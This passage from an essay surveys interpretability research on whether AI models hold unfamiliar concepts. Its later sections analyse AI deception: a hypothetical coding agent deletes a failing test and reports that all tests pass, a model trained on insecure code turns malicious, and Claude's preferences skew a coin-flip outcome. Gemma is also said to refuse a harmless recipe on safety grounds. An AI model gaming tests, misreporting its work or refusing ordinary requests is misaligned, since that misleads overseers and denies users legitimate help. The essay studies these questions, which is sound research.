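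Delavari and colleagues then taught 26 ophthalmologists to look for these features. Before the training, the ophthalmologists did no better than chance, and no better than 31 people without medical expertise. Afterwards their scores were higher by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect, but they may still have been less accurate than the network. If the standard deviation were 5 percentage points, for example, their scores would have risen from 50 percent to about 63.

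The ophthalmologists gained a skill without gaining a new concept. They already knew what a blood vessel is and could tell a darker area from a lighter one, but they hadn't known that these features differ between the sexes. Networks also outperformed specialists in the research on race and X-rays, but this study went further by giving the specialists something they could learn to see.

It is less clear that the doctors learned what the network does. Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024) presents the work as an explanation of the difference. But *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a study of patients in Kumejima, Japan, says the specific features behind such predictions remain hard to identify, even with heat maps and measurements. Both can be right, because male and female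 eyes may really differ in ways the network doesn't use. Korot and colleagues' network, for example, relied partly on the region of the fovea, the small area that provides sharp central vision, but none of the five features involves the fovea.

Researchers could settle the matter for each feature by editing a photograph, for example to lengthen the vessels or darken the area around the optic disc, and checking whether the network's answer changes. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) argue in *Explainable AI* that people can learn from AI systems if they combine explanation methods with causal reasoning. The retinal work shows why causal reasoning is needed. Without it, the network may have served only as a source of good guesses about the eye, which are useful to medicine but wouldn't tell us what distinctions the network draws. Delavari and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification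 of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, have since used similar methods to study how a common eye disease differs between men and women.

### New words for machine concepts

Neither the chess players nor the ophthalmologists were given a new word. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people need new words, or neologisms, for machines' concepts. A word can be specific enough to be informative yet general enough to use often, and people can combine it with other words. A new word can also help keep readers from assuming that a machine's concept matches a human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit whose activity tracked how positive or negative a text was, and called it the "sentiment neuron". If they had called the property it tracked "sentiment-M", with M for machine, readers would have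 remembered that it might differ from what people mean by sentiment.

Hewitt and colleagues answer the objection that people could always describe a machine's concept in existing words. They agree, but reply that the description might be too long to use. A language without the word "house" could still describe houses, but its speakers would find it hard to form words like "houseboat". Another objection is that human and machine concepts will converge as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect machines that outperform people to widen the gap, because those machines will do things we don't yet know how to do. But a machine can outperform people without having concepts they lack, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic.

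To show how a new word might work, they added one to Google's language model Gemma. A language model stores each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. They added a list for the new word, then trained the model on instructions containing the word, each with one answer to imitate and one to avoid. Training changed only the new word's numbers, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

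Two of their words convey human concepts to the model. One replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words". Gemma never met the length limits in their tests with "ensure", but it did so much more often with the new word. The other word asks for variety. When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would include a randomly chosen number only about 20 percent of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69 percent of the time. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

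The researchers meant a third word to work in the other direction, by showing people what Gemma considers a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the answers with the highest and lowest scores. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for one that was "extremely not good", it refused on safety grounds. On average, Gemma scored its answers to "extremely good" requests 3.8 out of 5 and its answers to "extremely not good" requests 3.2.

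People can learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, but they learn it by reading the answers and describing them in ordinary English. The word itself works like "gloobish" with semantic deference. It means "whatever Gemma scores highly", and someone who uses it gets such answers without knowing why they score well.

### Words that work for machines but not for people

The follow-up work asked whether a model can explain a new word. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones. They then asked Gemma what each word meant, and checked its reply by putting the reply into a new request in place of the word. The score is the share of the distance from Gemma's ordinary behaviour to the training examples that the request covers:

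(result − ordinary) / (examples − ordinary).

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the "single-sentence" word averaged 1.2. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of this word, it suggested "lack", among others. They then asked it to "Give me a lack answer", and the average fell to 15.8 sentences. The score is therefore (15.8 − 42.9) / (1.2 − 42.9), or 65 percent. The same request reduced the median for another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

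Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because it means brevity to the models but not to people. Some other unintuitive synonyms had weaker effects. "Unrivaled" increased flattery, scoring 25 percent, and "tiny" increased wrong answers, scoring 24 percent. On average, Gemma's best synonym for each new word scored 39 percent, compared with 92 percent for the new words themselves. Longer descriptions, which another model compiled from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire, scored 83 percent.

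In one exception, the researchers had trained a word to make Gemma use "like" very often. The word worked almost perfectly, scoring 103 percent, but Gemma's description of the word scored only 32 percent. A person who read a few of the answers could have stated the rule at once, so a failed self-description is poor evidence that a concept is hard to put into words.

"Lack" is a surprising word for a familiar concept. People who read about the experiment can learn that a "lack answer" is a short one, just as they might learn a foreign word. The link between the word and the behaviour remains strange, but people don't need to make the same association to understand what the models do. The link may also be less universal than it looks, because both models come from the same company and could have learned it from similar training data.

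A better candidate for an unfamiliar concept is a new word that Hewitt and colleagues call "likely". They trained it on answers to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma learned to produce such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when it was given only five examples in the request. People know roughly what a probable sentence is, but they can't tell which of two good answers Gemini would rate as more probable. The new word lets them ask for such answers, and even specify that the answers also be short or full of numbers. But they still can't recognise one without consulting Gemini, so they have gained only a label for the concept.

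The experiments measured how well words control models, but didn't test whether people learn anything by using those words. The chess study suggests a way to test this. Researchers could show people pairs of answers, tell them which answer in each pair is "likely", and then see whether they could pick the "likely" one in new pairs. If they could, and could also rewrite an answer to make it more "likely", the label would have helped them acquire a concept.

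### Proofs

Proofs written by AI systems need a similar test. A proof sets out every step, so mathematicians can check it without knowing how the machine found it, but they can also check it without learning a new idea. In 1976, two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ. The computer worked through well over a thousand cases, each of them simple. Many mathematicians accepted the result but complained that the proof didn't help them see why it was true.

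An AI system could write a new, correct and very long proof using only definitions that mathematicians already had. Mathematicians would learn an unfamiliar concept from the proof only if it relied on a distinction they had never drawn. They would show that they had learned the concept by using that distinction to solve a different problem without the machine's help.

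## Whether current methods could find an alien concept

So far, interpretability researchers have mostly found concepts in AI systems that they already had themselves, such as refusal, sentiment, place and time. Pierucci and colleagues find this puzzling, because a network could represent so much else. They compare it to the question, usually credited to the physicist Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen any sign of aliens in such a large universe.

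Mathematical theorems support the claim about what networks could represent. They show that a network with enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as one likes, and they don't require the network's intermediate steps to make sense to people. But they only show that a suitable network exists, and Freiesleben points out that there is a large gap between that and having a training procedure that finds it.

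One explanation for why researchers find familiar concepts in trained models is that the models mostly hold such concepts, perhaps because they learn from text that people wrote. The other is search bias, meaning that researchers find familiar concepts because their methods look for them. If researchers probed a model for 50 familiar properties and found 45, they would get the same result whether the model also used ten unfamiliar features or ten thousand.

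Both explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Future work | If models mostly hold familiar concepts | If search bias hides many others |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that rely less on human labels | They still find mostly familiar concepts | They find more features that nobody can name |
| Better tools for describing features | They supply names for most features that now lack one | Many important features remain unnamed |
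| Interventions on the unnamed parts | People can trace the effects to familiar concepts | Some effects are specific, but no familiar concept predicts them |

### Where human concepts enter the methods

Researchers train probes on labeled examples. A probe for tense, for instance, requires sentences that someone has marked as past or present, but nobody can label sentences for a concept they don't have.

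Other methods require researchers to choose a concept before they look inside the model. To find a direction for flattery, for example, they can collect flattering and unflattering answers, then subtract the model's average activations on the unflattering answers from its average on the flattering ones. The resulting direction may also reflect other differences between the two groups, such as length.

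Freiesleben discusses a method for image classifiers called testing with concept activation vectors. Researchers supply pictures with and without a basketball, find the direction that separates their activations, and check whether shifting activations along it changes the network's predictions. If the basketballs are the only orange objects in the pictures, the direction may represent orange. Freiesleben points out that the method can't discover which nonhuman concepts a network uses, because someone would have to supply examples of them.

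Some researchers instead start from a single unit and look for a concept that matches it. In a method called network dissection, people outline familiar things in a set of pictures, such as wheels or grass. Researchers then compare each outline with the region that most strongly activates the unit:

match = area in both regions / area in either region.

If both regions cover 100 pixels and share 46, the score is 46/154, or about 0.30. This was the best score among the published examples Freiesleben examined. The method's developers counted any score above 0.04 as a match. Two regions of this size can reach that by sharing just 8 pixels. Yet even in the network they considered most interpretable, only a small fraction of units passed, and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

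The low cut-off gave some units a familiar name on slight evidence, yet most units still had no name. Those unnamed units aren't good evidence of unfamiliar concepts, because networks can spread a concept across many units. Freiesleben's criticism is mainly about older image classifiers. He concludes that networks probably learn both human and nonhuman concepts, but rarely store human concepts in single units.

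Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to rebuild a model's activations *z* from a long list of features:

*z* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ.

Here *b* is a fixed starting point, each *d* is a feature's direction, and each *f* is that feature's strength for the current input. Training rewards accurate rebuilding while keeping most strengths at zero. A text about a rainy wedding might activate one feature for rain, another for weddings and a few dozen more out of many thousands.

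Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the sparse autoencoder to explain why observation depends on theory. They point out that using one means assuming that features are directions whose contributions add up, and that few are active at once. Particular designs require further assumptions. For example, keeping only a fixed number of the strongest features means assuming that a feature is seldom both weak and important. If a design keeps two features and the strengths are 9, 7 and 0.4, it drops the third, even if the model's answer depends on it.

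If the assumptions about form are wrong, a sparse autoencoder may break a single structure into familiar pieces. Pierucci and colleagues cite Engels and others, who found that some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it to calculate with days. A sparse autoencoder could represent the same information with seven features, one for each day. Each would have an obvious label, but the labels would leave out the circle.

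Human concepts enter again when researchers interpret the features. A person or another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by how many of its features get a sensible label. Suppose two autoencoders rebuild the activations equally well, but people can label 80 percent of the features in the first and 50 percent in the second. Most researchers would prefer the first, even if the second's features were closer to the distinctions the model uses.

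Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that people can't understand a network purely in its own terms, because even learning without labels requires some assumption about the structure of the data. Researchers who use a sparse autoencoder assume that a feature is a direction, but they don't have to assume what the direction distinguishes, so they could still isolate a distinction nobody has a word for. The main risk is that they would then dismiss the feature as noise or give it the nearest familiar name.

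### When a familiar name fits

Researchers therefore need a way to tell whether a name fits. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, propose one based on a game. Imagine that a person has a knob for each property of a picture, such as the size and brightness of a shape, and can watch the machine's features as she turns the knobs. She can give a feature the name "size" if it meets two conditions:

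1. While size stays fixed, turning the other knobs doesn't change the feature.
2. As size increases, the feature's average value always rises or always falls.

Suppose size *s* and brightness *b* both run from 1 to 9.

| Machine feature | What the person sees | Does "size" fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 2*s* + 3 | It rises with size and ignores brightness | yes |
| *s* + *b* | It also changes with brightness | no |
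| (*s* − 5)² | It falls until the shape is medium-sized, then rises | no |

The last feature has the value 9 for both a small shape of size 2 and a large one of size 8, so the name "size" would mislead people, though they could easily understand it as a measure of how far a shape is from medium size. A failed match shows only that the name tested is wrong. For example, researchers looked for black and white discs in Othello-GPT, but the network represented them as "mine" and "yours".

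A feature's name can also seem to fit when the feature carries other information, a problem known as concept leakage. Marconato and colleagues describe an experiment in which a network learned to report the shape and size of white figures on a black background. The figures were always in the centre during training, but in the test they were moved towards the top-right or bottom-left corner. A classifier given only the network's features for shape and size identified the nearer corner more often than chance, so those features also carried information about position. Checking whether they reported shape and size correctly wouldn't have revealed this.

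An unfamiliar distinction could go unnoticed in the same way if the label works on ordinary examples. The knob game would help only to a limited extent, because people can build knobs only for properties they have thought of. In the experiment, the researchers found the leak by varying position, a familiar property.

People also differ in which terms they understand. Marconato and colleagues note that the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Similarly, a pathologist or a poet may easily recognize a feature that a panel of computer scientists can't label.

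### What the tools leave unexplained

Even if every feature in a sparse autoencoder had a good label, the labels wouldn't cover the parts of activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) that some features also resist labelling, and that the features can leave unpredictable gaps in coverage. Unlabelled features and incomplete reconstruction are separate problems. A feature may be easy to detect but hard to name, while the missing part of an activation may come from familiar features that the autoencoder failed to separate.

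Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the list of features with ordinary text. Their method uses two language models, which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate rebuilding, which they score as

1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activation).

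If the average squared distance is 10 and the average squared error is 3, the score is 0.7. Always guessing the mean activation would score 0. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions left out 20 to 40 percent of the variation in the activations.

Human concepts still shape the method, even though no human chooses a concept for it to look for. At first the writing model produced nonsense, so the researchers gave both models a head start with summaries written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The head start alone brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. A penalty during training also helped keep the descriptions readable. A description can score well without being true, or even meaning anything to people.

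The score may therefore overstate what readers can learn. The second model might extract information from odd wording, much as Google's Gemma understood "lack" as a request for brevity. Some descriptions also get details wrong. For a text about a historical dynasty, a description might mention a king who doesn't appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme is usually more reliable than the details.

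The method can still find explanations that nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages. The researchers also tested whether a description had captured something the model used. They took the description of the model's activations at the end of a line about grabbing a carrot, changed "rabbit" to "mouse" along with related words, and converted both the original and the edited description back into activations. Adding the difference between them to the model's activations changed its planned rhyme about half the time.

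These findings all involve familiar concepts, as one would expect if models mostly hold such concepts. But they are weak evidence against search bias, because the method describes everything in English and so would have to leave out an unfamiliar concept or describe it with the nearest English phrase.

Another recent method separates what a model can put into words from the rest of its activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, look for a direction in the model's activations for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. They measure how a small change in a layer's activations would affect the final layer, both at the same point in the text and later, and average this over 1,000 prompts. From the average they calculate which direction would make the model more likely to produce each word. Averaging picks out directions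 that make the model ready to say a word in many contexts, not just in one.

"J-space" is their name for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. The part of an activation that lies in the J-space never accounts for more than 10 percent of the variation. Most of their results come from Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Much of the other 90 percent concerns familiar things. Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to talk about a particular concept, recorded its activations, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Typically, about 93 percent of the variation in the result lay outside the J-space, even though the model could name and discuss these concepts.

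The small part inside the J-space had most of the effect on what the model reported. In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped part of its representation of that item for the matching part of another item's. Swapping the part inside the J-space put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for the part outside. The latter figure fell to zero when the researchers also kept the new item from re-entering the J-space.

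The amount of variation a tool explains is a poor guide to how much the explained part matters. A description that recovers 80 percent of an activation could miss the part that determines the model's answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can interpret a network only to a chosen precision and by a chosen measure. The size of the unexplained remainder depends on both choices.

Models also use familiar concepts whose names don't appear in the J-space. When researchers asked Claude to continue a passage set in the past, it used the right tense, but "past" was never among the leading words in the J-space. When they instead asked it when the events took place, the word appeared while Claude was reading the same passage. Anthropic reports that when researchers prevented Claude from using its J-space, it could still speak fluently and recall simple facts, but it lost more complex kinds of reasoning.

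The J-space can't settle what the model's reasoning contains either. Every direction in it comes from an item in the model's vocabulary, so the method attaches a word to whatever it finds. It can miss a concept whose name takes several vocabulary items, and would miss one with no name. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the model's internal workspace only approximately and incompletely. The model could therefore use an unfamiliar concept in complex reasoning without that concept appearing in their results.

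### A test that starts without a name

Pierucci and colleagues propose reversing the usual order, so that researchers first find a stable structure in the model, then establish what it does, and only then ask what it means. Biologists who study animal communication already do something similar. A system called TweetyBERT learned the notes, syllables and phrases of canary song from unlabeled recordings, and people can study such units without knowing what they communicate.

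A candidate for an unfamiliar concept would have to meet three conditions:

1. Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
2. Intervening on it has specific and repeatable effects on the model's later computation or output.
3. Attempts to label it remain weak or inconsistent, even though the structure itself is stable.

To meet the first condition, the structure should reappear with new texts and differently worded prompts. The evidence is stronger if another method also finds it, because a sparse autoencoder can produce features that depend on how researchers trained it.

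The second condition rules out features that merely accompany something important. Menon and colleagues, whose work Pierucci and colleagues cite, found that a sparse autoencoder's features can match interpretable properties of the input but have little effect on the model's computation. If *Z* is the candidate's state and *Y* is an outcome, researchers want to know whether

P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z* + δ)) ≠ P(*Y* | do(*Z* = *z*)).

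The word "do" means that researchers set the state themselves instead of waiting for it to occur. They use the formula to test whether changing the state by δ changes the probability of the outcome.

Almost any large push to a model's activations can change its output, so researchers need to compare the candidate direction with random ones. Suppose pushing along the candidate direction raises the share of stories with a surprise ending from 10 to 30 percent, while equally large pushes in random directions raise it to 12 percent. About 18 of the 20 percentage points are then specific to the candidate. The researchers should also check that the stories remain fluent, since damage to the model could change their endings.

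Removing a candidate concept needs similar care. If its strength normally varies between 4 and 6, setting it to zero puts the model in a state it never otherwise enters. Any failure might then come from that unusual state rather than the concept's absence. Pierucci and colleagues therefore ask researchers to justify the value they substitute.

As in the study of male and female eyes, researchers who test many possibilities will find some striking connections by chance. Pierucci and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the candidate and the outcome on one set of data, then testing the connection between them on another with a fixed procedure.

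To test the third condition, several people or models could label the candidate independently, and others could use each label to predict which new texts would activate it. If one person wrote "legal deadlines", another wrote "irony", and neither label predicted the candidate's activity much better than chance, the candidate would lack a stable label, as the condition requires.

Pierucci and colleagues don't present a feature shown to meet all three conditions. Their examples of unfamiliar concepts are hypothetical, and they decline to treat the strange reasoning of Claude models in recent security incidents as an example. The studies of chess, X-rays and altered photographs haven't confirmed an alien concept either. The directions found in AlphaZero are among the better candidates, but the grandmasters' progress suggests that people can learn to use at least some of what these directions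 capture.

### Why a missing name is weak evidence

A mixture of familiar features could also pass the test, so passing wouldn't be enough to show that a concept is unfamiliar. In an example Freiesleben discusses, researchers generated several pictures that strongly activated one unit in an image classifier. Some people may see cat heads in them, others the fronts of cars or the bodies of bees. If the unit responds to all three, it will do so repeatedly, interventions on it may affect all three classes, and people will disagree about its label, even though each part of the mixture is familiar.

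Pierucci and colleagues cite research by Elhage and others showing that small networks can use overlapping directions to represent more features than they have dimensions, provided the features seldom occur together. A unit that responds to cats, cars and bees may therefore be a by-product of limited space rather than evidence of a concept that unites them.

Researchers could try to split a candidate concept into parts and intervene on each separately. If the effects of the parts added up to the effect of the whole, a mixture would be the simpler explanation. Evidence for a single concept would be stronger if the whole had an effect on the model that none of the parts had, and if the model used the same distinction in new situations.

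The labelling method may also be inadequate. Someone reading short excerpts could easily miss a pattern like the "syntactic braid" that a program could detect. Researchers should therefore test the method on features whose meaning they already know, including some that are hard to spot.

If unfamiliar concepts are rare, most of the features that a method fails to name could still represent familiar concepts. Suppose a model has 10,000 features, 1 percent of them are unfamiliar, and the method fails to name 95 percent of the unfamiliar features and 20 percent of the familiar ones. It would leave 95 unfamiliar and 1,980 familiar features unnamed, so fewer than one in twenty unnamed features would be unfamiliar. If better tools cut the failure rate on familiar features to 1 percent, only 99 of them would remain unnamed, and about half of all unnamed features would be unfamiliar.

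Researchers could sample features by their effect on the model's output, without first checking whether they are easy to name, and ask specialists from many fields to label them. This would avoid relying on hand-picked successes. Search bias would become a less convincing explanation for why the features found so far are mostly familiar if most of the sample was familiar too, and a more convincing one if many important features still couldn't be named or broken into familiar parts after repeated attempts.

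Even then, researchers would have to try teaching such a feature to people, as they did with AlphaZero's chess concepts, before they had good reason to call it alien in the strict sense.

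## What this means for interpreting behaviour and explanations

People who use AI agents have to describe what an agent did long before anyone can trace its features, and they usually do so in ordinary psychological words. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program with ten tests. The agent gets nine to pass, deletes the tenth, and reports "All tests pass." This is literally true of the nine remaining tests, but a manager who reads it will think the program works. The engineer who discovers the deletion writes in her log that the agent was deceptive.

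### Three readings of "deceptive"

She might call the agent deceptive and mean only that its report would give a reasonable reader a false belief about something that matters. To support this claim, she needs the report, the record of the agent's actions, and some knowledge of what the manager would conclude, but she doesn't need to know anything about the network. But a stuck fuel gauge also gives drivers false beliefs, so most people would want more evidence than this before calling something deceptive.

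By calling the agent a deceiver, the engineer might also be predicting what it will do next. A deceiver misleads people when the truth would put it at a disadvantage, and is more careful when somebody is likely to check. An agent that has only learned to tidy up and write a cheerful summary after every job should behave much the same whoever is reading. To tell which kind she has, she can write down how each would behave and then give the agent new jobs.

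| New situation | If the agent deceives | If it writes routine summaries |
|---|---|---|
| The manager says she will compare the tests with the original list | Fewer misleading reports | About as many |
| The company rewards honest reports of failure as highly as success | Fewer misleading reports | About as many |
| The manager asks whether the agent removed any tests | It often denies it | It usually admits it |

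If misleading reports fell from 40 in 100 jobs to 5 in 100 when the manager promised to check, we would have some reason to trust the word "deceptive" as a predictor.

Finally, she might mean that the word names the internal cause of the report. The agent would have represented that the test failed and that the manager would think otherwise, and the second representation would have helped produce the report. To support this, researchers would have to find the state that carries the information about the manager's beliefs, change it without changing the information about the test, and see whether the report changes. They would need the same controls as in the test for a candidate alien concept, such as equally large changes in random directions.

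Correctly predicting that an agent will produce fewer misleading reports for a manager who promised to check doesn't establish that the agent represents the manager's beliefs. During training, it might have learned a rule such as "delete failing tests unless the request mentions checking". Following that rule would lead to the same behaviour without the agent representing anyone's beliefs.

### Beliefs as tools for prediction

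The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that successful prediction was enough to justify saying that a system has beliefs. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) describes a strategy that people routinely use on each other. An observer assumes that a system is rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever would satisfy those wants if the beliefs were true. Someone who knows nothing about programming can use this strategy to predict that a chess computer will take an undefended queen. According to Dennett, if the strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in detail, there is no further fact about whether the system really has those beliefs.

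On this view, the engineer may call the agent deceptive once her predictions succeed, even if researchers never find a state inside it corresponding to the intention to deceive. She also gets a short description she can use immediately, which a list of activations would not give her.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, groups Dennett with W. V. O. Quine and Donald Davidson as philosophers who interpreted minds from behaviour, and notes that their approach has gradually fallen out of favour. A standard objection is that systems can behave alike for very different reasons. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length and looks up each reply as it goes. The intentional stance would work perfectly on this machine in conversation, but few people think the machine would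 understand anything it said.

Nobody could build Block's machine, because there are too many possible conversations, but the objection still applies in practice. An agent that follows the rule about checking behaves like a deceiver only where the rule happens to give the same result. If the manager writes "I'll go through the list with Priya on Monday", a deceiver should recognise the danger, while the rule might not apply because the message doesn't contain the word "checking". Different mechanisms usually produce different behaviour in some case, but testers have to think of that case, and knowing the mechanism helps them do so.

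The stance is also poorly suited to detecting unfamiliar concepts. The interpreter describes the agent's beliefs in her own words, and she can use those descriptions to predict its behaviour well even if the agent draws slightly different distinctions.

### Listing a system's attitudes

Chalmers wants interpretability researchers to look inside a system and find out what it believes, wants and intends. Philosophers call these states propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as the belief that the tenth test fails. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough to identify these attitudes. If "kill" and "humans" are active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when researchers know the proposition, they still have to find out whether the system believes it, wants it to be true, or is only supposing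 it.

His long-term aim is a "thought logging" system that would take the facts about a network's computation and list its most important attitudes over time. If the coding agent was deceptive in the full sense, the log might include these entries:

- Belief: the tenth test fails.
- Belief: if I delete the test, the manager will think the program works.
- Goal: the manager thinks the program works.

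An agent that had misunderstood its job could do the same thing because it believed the tenth test was out of date and aimed to keep only current tests.

To justify an entry, researchers need a theory of what gives an internal state its content. Chalmers describes two principles that many theories use. The first, which probes mainly test, is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. For example, a unit that responds reliably to cats may represent cats. The second, which interventions mainly test, is that a state represents whatever it directs later processing towards. If strengthening the state makes a model talk about cats, that is also evidence that it represents cats.

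Researchers have made some progress in identifying simple beliefs. Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name went with which country. Together, the probes could recover a proposition such as "Greg lives in Italy". But researchers could train them only because they already knew who lived where, and it isn't obvious how to extend the method to goals. This is a serious problem for the engineer, because an accusation of deception depends mainly on the system's goal.

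Attempts to edit a model's beliefs have also had mixed results. Researchers altered a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it then advised people to fly to Rome to see it. But when they gave it the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person who believed the tower was in Rome would connect the two whichever was mentioned first, so the edit seems to have changed something narrower than a belief.

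Sparse autoencoders could supply a longer list of candidates, but the labels on their features can be misleading. Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for sycophancy, or insincere flattery, in a Claude model. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without thinking about sycophancy, or even having the concept. Similarly, a feature labelled "deception" might be active because the model is reading a story about a liar, because its own answer is misleading, or because it has the goal of misleading someone. Only the last would support the third entry in the log.

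Chalmers argues that even if AI systems have no minds, and so no beliefs to list, researchers can study their "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, whether or not it believes or wants anything. Some critics might object that language models contradict themselves too often to have beliefs. Chalmers accepts that a model may have no stable belief on a matter if its answer changes with the wording of the question. If the agent called the tenth test current in one conversation and out of date in another, the engineer should hesitate before writing that it knew the truth and hid it.

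The programme works best if people can state what the system believes. Chalmers allows that some propositions may not be expressible in any sentence of our language, and suggests that a log might need new notation for them. But a new symbol would be only a label, like "gloobish", until somebody could teach the log's readers the concept.

### A character and whatever lies beneath it

Treating today's AI assistants as human-like characters may make them easier to interpret. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that this often lets people predict an assistant's behaviour. A language model first learns to continue text of all kinds, which requires it to simulate the people, fictional characters and machines in that text. Later training then selects and refines one character, the Assistant. On this account, calling the Assistant deceptive is like calling a character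 in a novel deceptive. The description can be true and useful even if it would make no sense when applied to the underlying network.

The model explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers train a language model to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, it may also start saying it wants to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that this happens because a malicious person might secretly put security holes in somebody's program, so the training makes the Assistant more malicious in general. If the requests in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code, a helpful person would write it too, and the broader change doesn't occur.

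Evidence from inside networks supports this. Wang and colleagues found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-4o that controls much of this wider misbehaviour. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Lu and colleagues found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction exists before the later training, when it seems to represent helpful professionals.

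If the account is right, the coding agent's deception should resemble human deception in its internal representations as well as in its behaviour. Researchers could then train a probe on stories about human liars and use it to detect deception in the agent. Marks and colleagues see this as a reason for optimism about checking models for dangerous traits. But they warn that the evidence may be skewed, because features that survive from the first stage of training may be easier to interpret than those that appear later.

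The main alternative is the "shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in horror fiction. It holds that the underlying network has goals of its own and uses the Assistant character as a mask. Such an agent needn't have a human-like psychology, since it isn't one of the characters in the text. Game-playing networks show that goal-directed behaviour can arise without human examples. But language models behave less like a hidden agent when researchers remove the chat format. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without that format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file. Marks and colleagues take this as evidence against strong versions of the shoggoth view, though an underlying agent might have no reason to do anything noticeable in such a setting.

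In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a message from a user who was flipping a coin. Heads meant that Claude would get a harmless probability problem, and tails meant that it would have to write a program for poisoning people. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. In variants of this test, the model before its later training usually gave the two results about equal probability. The missing word was part of the user's message, so Claude's preferences had affected text that the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing.

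This result suggests that there is an agent behind the Assistant persona, but there are other possible explanations. The Assistant's traits may carry over into everything the network writes, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which things go as the Assistant would like. Dumas mentions in a post on the forum LessWrong that the persona itself might be steering the text. All these explanations predict more heads than tails, so the result is evidence against the model being a neutral predictor, but it doesn't show what has the preference.

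Marks and colleagues also have to explain mistakes that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. They compare these mistakes to a character in a novel saying that water boils at 50 °C. The author may want the character to be wrong, may not know the right temperature, or may be using the digits to send somebody a secret message. Only the secret message would be evidence against their account, and they think that most odd mistakes come from the network's limits, which are like the author's ignorance.

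That may be true, but it makes the account harder to test. If human-like behaviour supports it and strange behaviour is put down to poor acting, almost nothing can count against it. A fair test would specify in advance which strange behaviour the network is capable enough to avoid.

A third possibility is that a system misleads people even though none of the characters it simulates lies. Marks and colleagues imagine a language model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play an Alice who pretends not to know, or it might learn to switch to Bob, who really doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up.

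A user who asked only about the Olympics couldn't tell whether Alice was lying or the system had switched to Bob. She might find out by asking about the Olympics and a 2022 election in the same question, since Alice would know the election result and Bob wouldn't. A probe trained on human liars might detect Alice's lying but miss the switch to Bob. If the system had switched, "deceptive" would fit its behaviour as a whole and predict its answers on the forbidden subject, but no character would intend to deceive.

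Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. They didn't notice it becoming a worse guide during 2025, when companies greatly expanded the later stage of training, but they think it could become one if that stage keeps growing.

### Plausible explanations that are unfaithful

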